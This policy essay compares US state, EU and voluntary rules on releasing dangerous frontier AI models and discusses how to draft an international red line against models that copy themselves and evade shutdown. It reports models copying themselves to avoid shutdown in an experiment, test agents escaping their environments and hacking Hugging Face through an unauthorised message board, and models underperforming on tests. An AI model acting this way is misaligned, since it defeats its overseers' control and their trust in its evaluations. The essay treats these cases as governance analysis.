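State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models of similar ability. A developer had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The bill also prohibited wide release if an unreasonable risk remained that a person could use those capabilities to cause such a harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

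A developer could avoid both bans by making a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, even after outside experts had modified it. A developer that made the determination before training had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A model also qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than one already cleared.

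The California Legislature passed the final version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August. It dropped the ban on training. Instead, before training a model, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol, and had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An ordinary signed statement of compliance replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury.

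The release ban survived and became stricter in some respects. "Shall not" replaced "refrain", and the ban now covered the developer's own use of a model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. An analysis for a California Assembly committee also lists the deletion of the "limited duty exemption", a later name for the positive safety determination. Without that exemption, the ban applied to every model within the bill's scope. But the bill now covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from one of those.

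Legislators also changed what the attorney general could do about a violation. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, the most significant amendment let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened, and the AI company Anthropic had asked for it. The final text supports this description for fines but not for injunctions. Under the February text, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation but an injunction only after harm or an imminent threat. The August text allowed an injunction for any violation and limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat. This was arguably an improvement for a release ban, because an injunction can stop a release rather than only punish it.

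Neither version was a bright line in the strict sense, because "unreasonable risk" is a standard.

### The veto and the law that followed

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

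Newsom didn't mention the release ban, so the message doesn't show whether he objected to it. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, makes it more likely that he did. It too applies to models above 10^26 operations, and it reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so selecting models by size was probably not the decisive problem. In his defence, a crude threshold matters less when the duties it triggers are light.

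According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. None of these duties stops them from releasing a model. An analysis for a California Assembly committee interpreted Newsom's veto as a response to the "evidence dilemma", the difficulty of regulating a risk before there is much evidence about it. Disclosure fits that interpretation quite well because it produces evidence, but it leaves open what the state should do if the evidence is alarming.

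SB 53 does have some force, because a large developer must "implement, comply with" and publish its framework, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). If a company writes that it will never release a model above a certain threshold and then does so, it breaks the law. But the company sets the threshold itself and can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small. Another California Assembly analysis records that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Under the final SB 1047, a developer that had spent $200 million on computing could have paid up to $20 million for a first violation that caused harm.

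### New York repeals its ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

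The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses this ban under the heading "strict liability", which normally means liability without proof of carelessness. That label slightly overstates how strict the ban was. The ban depended on the risk and not on the developer's efforts to reduce it, but a court deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable" would probably consider what the developer could have known and done. The act also protected developers from blame for harm caused by other people unless the harm was foreseeable and preventable.

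Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. In an attached memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that she had agreed changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed those changes on 27 March 2026. They removed the deployment ban, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

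The replacement bill from the New York State Senate (2026) went well beyond clarification, repealing the whole article and putting in a new one modelled on SB 53. The copying is visible in the lawmakers' list of AI's benefits, which includes "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a phrase that also appears in SB 1047.

One sentence in the new act still forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The prohibition does not depend on how dangerous a model is, so a developer that files the statement, pays its share and follows its own framework may release a model that could help someone make a weapon.

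The maximum fines for other violations fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and the new article no longer mentions injunctions. The article is broader in a few respects, though. The definition of catastrophic risk now starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100, and it includes models that evade their developer's control. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can also add reporting requirements.

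The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, and Hochul signed it shortly before Christmas. On a literal reading, the ban may therefore have been in force for about a week in March 2026, though nobody seems to have tried to enforce it. The amendment then postponed the act to 1 January 2027.

The memorandum is good evidence that the governor demanded the change, but not of who persuaded her. Her complaint about specificity was fair, because "unreasonable risk" gives developers very little idea of where the limit is. But vagueness is also a reason to write a more specific ban, which the amendment didn't attempt. Its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, tried to restore some of what the amendment had removed in a May 2026 bill, which went to committee. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require the regulator to set minimum standards for developers'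 frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This wording still relies on the term "unreasonable".

### The EU code: a limit that the developer sets

The AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm that such models could cause. It doesn't forbid the release of a model that is too dangerous. A code of practice explains how developers can meet the requirement, and they may sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act.

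The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, commented on their drafts. The first draft, of November 2024, already asked developers to identify the level at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and to set out how they would decide whether to go ahead. The third draft, of March 2025, required them to compare each model's risks with criteria fixed in advance and use the result in that decision. The final code, of July 2025, states that signatories will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

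If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer has to do the following before it proceeds:

- hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw it if it is already on the market, as necessary
- add safety or security measures
- assess the risks again and decide again whether they are acceptable

This stopping rule covers development as well as release, but each signatory defines "acceptable" for itself. It must set measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, leave a margin for error, and justify its choices to the AI Office. The code doesn't ban any specific capability outright.

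The list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank during drafting. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. The final list has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The stopping rule probably survived because it let companies set the limit themselves, and because many of them had already promised much the same in Seoul. The drafting procedure may also have helped. Participants could comment but had no veto, so a company that disliked the rule had to persuade the experts writing the text. In the 2019 expert group, which worked by consensus, members who objected could get the words "red lines" removed.

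OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's own duties bind all six companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can therefore stop a release, a power that neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives a regulator.

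### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise is close to a flat prohibition and, like the first version of SB 1047, it covers development. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise.

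Some companies already had such policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. That December, OpenAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still posed a "critical" risk.

Both companies later made their promises depend on what competitors do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some of its recommended safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment.

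Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued mainly that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also found that tests often couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments, which had moved slowly. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

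Anthropic replaced the commitment with a published safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models. Like the two states, it moved from a promise to stop to a promise to disclose. *Time* reported that the company would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause badly hurts the company that makes it and may reduce the total risk very little. But if every developer reasons this way, none will stop. This makes it an argument for a rule that binds them all, but California's governor vetoed such a rule and New York repealed one. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for competitors, although a company that sets its own thresholds can usually find a way to stay below them.

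Laws such as SB 53 may make companies more cautious about promising to stop. A voluntary promise is easy to make, but once it is part of a legally required framework, the state can fine the company for breaking it. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason, and a fine of $1 million would hardly have influenced a company of its size.

### One model under each rule

A hypothetical company has spent $200 million on computing to train a model. The company's tests show that the model could guide someone with basic training through most of the work of making a biological weapon. Filters block requests for this help, but outside testers get past them in two days.

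| Rule | May the company release the model now? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Probably not, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Probably not, with the same remedy |
| SB 53 | Yes, once it has published a summary of the risk, unless its own framework rules this out |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same, if it has also filed its disclosure statement |
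| EU code of practice | Not if the risk is unacceptable under its own criteria |
| Seoul commitments | Not if the risk is above its own threshold, but nobody can enforce this |

Disclosure could still lead the company to fix the filters first, because otherwise customers, insurers and journalists would read that testers had beaten them in two days. But the company could also describe the result in general terms, since both states require only a summary and allow it to redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

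### Objections to release bans

Developers often object that no test can show that a model is safe. Testers who ask the wrong questions may miss a dangerous ability that someone later finds a way to bring out. This was a strong objection to the first version of SB 1047, which required developers to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, answered that the amended bill required only reasonable care, so that "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". That is right about most of the developer's duties. But the release ban itself didn't mention care, so a careful developer could still have worried that a court would later judge the risk unreasonable.

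Uncertain tests are a weak reason to prefer disclosure, because developers who can't tell whether a model is dangerous will also publish unreliable assessments. Under a release ban, an unreliable test may keep a useful model off the market, but under a disclosure law it may allow the release of a dangerous one, mostly harming people other than those who ran the test.

Liability was another concern. Brookings replied that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so SB 1047 mostly spelled out what care means for the largest models. This is persuasive about the duty but less so about enforcement, because a negligence claim generally comes after someone has been hurt, while the bill let the state go to court earlier, as its supporters wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) defended New York's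 original rule because it "would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public".

The objection about open models is harder to answer because anyone can download and modify one, and the developer can't take it back. SB 1047 covered many modified copies as well as the original, and it counted removing safeguards as a modification, so developers had to consider what strangers might do. Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could publish any model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked specific, highly hazardous capabilities. The final bill's shutdown requirement also applied only to copies the developer controlled.

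The reply shows that the bill didn't forbid open models, but a release ban does treat them more strictly. In the example above, the company might make its model lawful by improving the filters and keeping the model on its own servers, but not by publishing it with the same filters, because users could remove them. Open models are treated more strictly because of the danger, not out of hostility to openness. This would still burden researchers and small companies that rely on free models, increasingly so as ordinary open models became more capable.

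The objections explain why legislators might want a narrower ban or better tests, but they don't show that publishing a framework achieves what a ban would. New York's lawmakers could have taken a middle course by keeping the ban and letting the regulator define unreasonable risk over time, as S10456 would now partly do.

### What Congress may change

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the states have settled on disclosure for now.

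Congress could override state AI laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft that would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

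Two other federal proposals would restore a power to stop a release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would forbid anyone to deploy a covered model without taking part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. This ban is much easier to apply than an "unreasonable risk" standard, because it only requires checking whether the developer complies with the programme. But the ban depends on taking part in testing rather than on how dangerous the model is, so a developer could comply and still have a dangerous model.

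*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to place a duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws. An official would decide about each model, so this would be a licensing power more than a red line. It would still go further than the state laws, which leave the decision to the company, but not as far as proposals for international red lines.

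### The five survival measures

| Rule | Conduct | Actors | Exceptions | Verb | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Training or releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers of models above 10^26 operations or of similar ability | Models with a positive safety determination | "refrain from" | Replaced by later versions |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Releasing or using such a model; no ban on training | Developers of models that also cost over $100 million, or over $10 million to adapt | Training and evaluation; conflicting federal contracts | "shall not" | Vetoed |
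| SB 53, 2025 | None banned for being too dangerous; a duty to publish a framework and follow it | Developers with revenue over $500 million; lighter duties for smaller ones | Redactions, for example for trade secrets | "shall" publish and comply | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Training and evaluation; academic research | "shall not" | Signed in December 2025, repealed by the March 2026 amendment |
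| RAISE Act, as amended | Deploying without a disclosure statement; otherwise much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Redactions; academic research | "shall" publish; "no … may" deploy without filing | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU code, July 2025 | Proceeding with a model whose systemic risks the developer finds unacceptable | Signatories | None, but signatories set the criteria | "will only proceed" if acceptable | Voluntary; the Act's duties behind it are binding, with fines since August 2026 |
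| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Developing or deploying a model above the company's own thresholds | Companies that signed | None | "commit not to" | Voluntary; Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026 |

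## How a red line on dangerous capabilities could be drafted to last

Existing rules on releasing dangerous AI models either let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable or require only disclosure. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have proposed an international agreement that would be stricter, naming abilities no AI system may have. Governments have not adopted one and the wording is still open, so drafters can prepare for the kinds of edits that weakened earlier bans.

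### Three proposals

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines. Under them, AI systems should not:

- be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance"
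- "unduly increase" their own power and influence
- make anyone "substantially" more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves that cause "serious financial losses" or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines

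The words "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" make these apparently flat bans into standards. The subject of each sentence is also an AI system, so no person or company would be breaking the rule. The scientists partly fixed this later in the statement by asking developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued later from Venice, added that developers must demonstrate this to their national authorities. Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

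The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines "by the end of 2026", with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament.

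The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. One example on its website would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign credits this line to the scientists, but its wording differs from theirs. It now applies to what people do, namely developing and deploying systems, but it no longer covers small improvements, and "approval and assistance" has become "authorization". A tester can check whether a system needs human help to copy itself, but authorization may only mean that a manager clicks a button and the system does the rest.

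The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, came up in all its workshops. Agreeing on areas is much easier than agreeing on wording. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of these workshops, lists seven areas but notes that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus".

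The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, for agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI "does what we want", and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
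- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of the four guardrails forbids a specific act, despite the talk of a line in the sand. A day earlier, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute had told Burnham in a letter that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The first guardrail would therefore rule out every advanced model if it were read as a ban, but it rules out none if it is read as an aim.

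| Measure | Beijing statement | Global Call's example on self-replication | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Five abilities or behaviours | Developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves | No act forbidden so far |
| Actors | "No AI system"; developers have to prove compliance | None named | Mainly developers |
| Exceptions | Copying or improvement with human approval and assistance | The same with human authorization | None needed |
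| Verb | "should" | "prohibiting" | None in the guardrails |
| Legal status | Scientists' statement | Campaign's example for a future treaty | Proposal for a G20 agreement |

### What governments have done

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced models.

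*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the president of Finland published on 21 September 2026, is the leaders' statement that comes closest to a red line. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Someone would still have to define those thresholds, and crossing one would lead to a meeting of states.

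In November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to independent testing, but their commitments do not include a list of things that nobody may build or release.

Neither the United States nor China was among the countries behind these two documents. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). But that same week, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). China is also backing a new intergovernmental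 body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (MLex, *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation*, 2026).

UN officials have been more willing to use the term "red lines". In July, Secretary-General António Guterres named them as one of four priorities at a UN dialogue in Geneva, according to IISD. The campaign had hoped the meeting would produce an agreed list, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* does not include red lines among the recurring themes it lists from the official summary. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In November, Guterres asked countries for a framework to manage AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*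 (2026).

By the end of 2026, the campaign wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching treaty talks. None of these documents does either, and governments will very probably miss the deadline. Most of what they have agreed concerns testing and reporting. This may be useful groundwork, since a ban on a capability needs a test that countries accept. But it could also become a substitute for the ban, as disclosure did in California and New York.

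Britain's plan has a similar weakness. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Other countries will therefore have no British statute to copy. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 normally works by consensus, so if Britain wants a prohibition in the compact, it should probably put it in the first draft.

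### Four choices for the drafter

A rule can forbid a use of AI, a capability or an act of development. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly separates red lines on what people do with AI from red lines on what AI systems do by themselves.

Uses are the easiest to observe. In the twenty jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, about half of the bans on uses are in binding law, and about half specify how to detect violations. But evidence of a violation usually appears after the act, which is too late if the act is releasing a virus.

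A ban on an ability can work earlier, but abilities are hard to measure. A single success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools. BGR describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to copy themselves when they were about to be shut down. Some did, but only after the researchers had given them software and instructions for operating a computer. The ability depended on both the model and its tools, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

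A ban on development applies at the earliest stage. Regulators can find a large training run by the chips and electricity it uses, and the Beijing scientists proposed registering runs above a certain size. But before a model is trained, nobody knows for sure what it will be able to do, and size is only a rough guide.

A ban can be absolute, applying whether or not anyone has tested the model, or triggered, starting only when a test gives a certain result. OpenAI's safety framework, as the Global Call quotes it, uses a trigger. At a "critical" level of cyber-offence ability, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Developers can follow a triggered ban more easily, but it gives them a reason to test less thoroughly. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which is the danger behind the Beijing line on deception. An absolute ban avoids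 the incentive to test badly, but a developer may break it without knowing.

Most existing thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's then-current framework 25% for quantifying its thresholds. Only the threshold for automated AI research was fairly precise, and Anthropic had not explained how it would measure this.

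A numerical red line can fail to track the risk that people are worried about. As a researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes." Developers can also stay just below the number.

Small samples also make test results less reliable. Suppose a model copies itself in 3% of attempts. A tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of seeing no successes, and would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 10,000 users later try it once each, about 300 will succeed.

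Developers could test their own models, which they know best, but they also lose the most money if a model fails. Government institutes and independent testers have less reason to overlook a failure, but they depend on the developer for access. The leaders' call of September 2026 therefore asks for "sufficient access", which is another standard rather than a bright line. The Global Call suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could compare results across countries, though governments might not give it access to their most secret models.

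Who bears the burden of proof also matters. The Beijing scientists put it on developers. The AI Security Institute's letter warns that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. If that is right, no developer could meet a strict burden of proof for those systems, and the red line would work as a moratorium. Some supporters may want that, but they should expect governments to recognize that the red line would have this effect.

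### One clause and five edits

The clause "No one shall release a model able to copy itself and evade shutdown" is short and covers everyone. "Copy itself" presumably means putting a working copy on another computer, and "evade shutdown" means a copy keeps running after the people in charge try to stop it.

In a hypothetical case, a company's model did both in 3 of 100 attempts, using ordinary software for controlling a computer. The clause forbids the company from releasing the model, because three successes show that it can do both. Each edit in the table makes one change to the original clause.

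| Edit | Clause after the edit | What it leaves permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition | The same, with "copy itself" defined as making an exact copy without outside tools | Releasing this model, since it used outside tools; releasing a model that builds a slightly different successor |
| Exception | "… except where necessary for security research" | Giving it to any customer with a plausible research project |
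| Scope exclusion | The same, with a later article: "This agreement does not apply to national security" | Supplying it to an army or intelligence service, or to their contractors |
| Weaker verb | "Developers should avoid releasing …" | Releasing it after thinking about the advice |
| Disclosure | "No one shall release … without publishing a risk assessment" | Releasing it on the day the assessment appears |

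The exception and the disclosure edit would be the easiest to defend in a negotiation, since security researchers need dangerous models to study and few people want to argue against publishing risks. The narrower definition might attract the least attention because it could pass for a technical correction.

Even without edits, the original clause would not apply to a model that escapes from the laboratory, because it covers only release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The final version of SB 1047 partly addressed such escapes by also covering a developer's own use of a model, but it exempted testing.

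### Wording and procedures that would resist the edits

To guard against a narrower definition, drafters can define copying by its result and include the tools users will have when judging whether a system can copy itself. In the Beijing statement, copying already includes creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities." The definition should be in the same article as the ban and require the same majority to change. However, a broad definition also covers useful software. Any AI agent that manages servers can probably start a copy of a model whose files it can reach, so the rule has to rely on the words "evade shutdown" to distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones. This wording works poorly for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot shut down strangers' copies. Drafters would have to specify that the test is whether a copy resists shutdown by the person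 running it.

An exception is harder to stretch if it names a place and a procedure instead of a purpose. "Testing on computers with no outside connection, with the authority's permission, for up to one year" leaves much less room for interpretation than "necessary for security research". The landmine treaty has a comparable exception, for the minimum number of mines needed for training. Small laboratories would bear most of the burden, since they may not be able to afford such computers or wait for permission. An expiry date also helps, because anyone who wants to keep the exception has to justify it again.

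Drafters can resist a scope exclusion by naming state bodies and their contractors in the clause and by forbidding reservations, which are declarations that let a state opt out of part of a treaty. This would probably lose the most signatures. A smaller concession than a full exclusion is to exempt military laboratories from inspection but not from the ban. Other countries couldn't check compliance, but an official who approved a release would still be breaking the law.

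Whether a prohibition uses "shall not" or "should not" depends mostly on the negotiating procedure. Supporters can agree on "shall not" before they discuss anything else, and admit only governments that accept it to the negotiation, as the organisers of the landmine talks did. A two-thirds voting rule would stop a single state from weakening "shall" to "should" on the last night. But the states that stay away may be the ones with the most advanced models. The landmine treaty still protected many people despite such absences, but one absent country could be enough to defeat the purpose of a ban on models that can copy themselves across borders.

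Disclosure is best kept as a separate duty, with a sentence in the ban such as "Publication does not permit release." Otherwise negotiators can offer disclosure as a replacement for the ban. An authority also needs the power to stop a release, or the ban will depend on lawsuits after the harm has happened. Using that power takes staff who understand the models, and they will sometimes block a harmless one.

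With all these changes, the clause might read:

> No one, including a state body or its contractor, shall release or use a model that can, with tools available to its users, start a working copy of itself or of a similarly capable model and keep it running against its operator's orders. The authority may permit testing for up to one year on computers with no outside connection. Publishing a risk assessment does not permit release.

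This longer version is still a rule, but it has three sentences instead of one and many more words to argue about. It also loses some of what Schelling valued in "no gas", because nobody would arrive at this wording without a negotiation. It may be sensible to keep the short clause as the headline and use the longer text to define it. The longer text still wouldn't stop a company from training such a model and storing it, and somebody could then steal it.

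### Whether to draw these lines now

Supporters argue that bans are easiest before anyone depends on the technology, as with blinding lasers. The Beijing scientists wanted tests for their red lines ready before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them. The Global Call adds that waiting leaves less technical and political room to act. It cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as proof that rivals can agree.

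Those treaties are mixed evidence. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, but they could count and weigh those weapons. The biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. A forbidden AI model is a file, so checking for one is more like checking for biological weapons.

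The AI researchers interviewed about automated research were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. One warned that lines drawn too early "could handicap beneficial development". Another found self-improvement hard to define because ordinary AI work already includes a little of it. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

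The dual-use objection is stronger for some abilities than for others. The skills that help someone attack a computer network also help to defend it, so a ban on them would hurt defenders. A ban on self-improvement is even harder to draft, because companies now depend on it. Faisal reports Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research and development, and a ban broad enough to cover this work would face opponents who barely existed when the scientists met in Beijing. In *Statement*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) still calls for a halt to recursive self-improvement. Companies' growing reliance on it makes a halt less likely, but also more urgent if the danger is real. The objection is weaker for the ability to keep running against an operator's orders, because few legitimate products need it.

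Another criticism of lists of forbidden abilities comes from *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026), which argues that case-by-case red lines are reactive because people add each one after discovering a new dangerous output. It proposes looking for patterns in a model's reasoning that make such outputs more likely. That might help testers, but it would make a poor prohibition for now, because a company can understand "do not release a model that evades shutdown" much better than a rule about how a model reasons.

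The objection that premature bans bind only the careful is strongest against voluntary promises and national laws. The Beijing scientists' answer was to let companies sell in global markets only if their home countries enforce the red lines. A large company would probably take that seriously. But a developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose, and closing a market does not remove files that people have already downloaded.

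Uncertain tests are a reason to delay a numerical threshold, but less of a reason to delay the ban itself. Governments could agree now on the conduct, the actors and the verb for the clause on copying and shutdown, and leave the test to a technical annex that experts update by majority vote. That would settle the most contested words before many companies have a model to protect. However, changes to the annex could weaken the ban. An expert committee that raised the limit from three successes in 100 attempts to thirty would narrow the ban without changing its wording, so any such change should at least require a public vote and published reasons.
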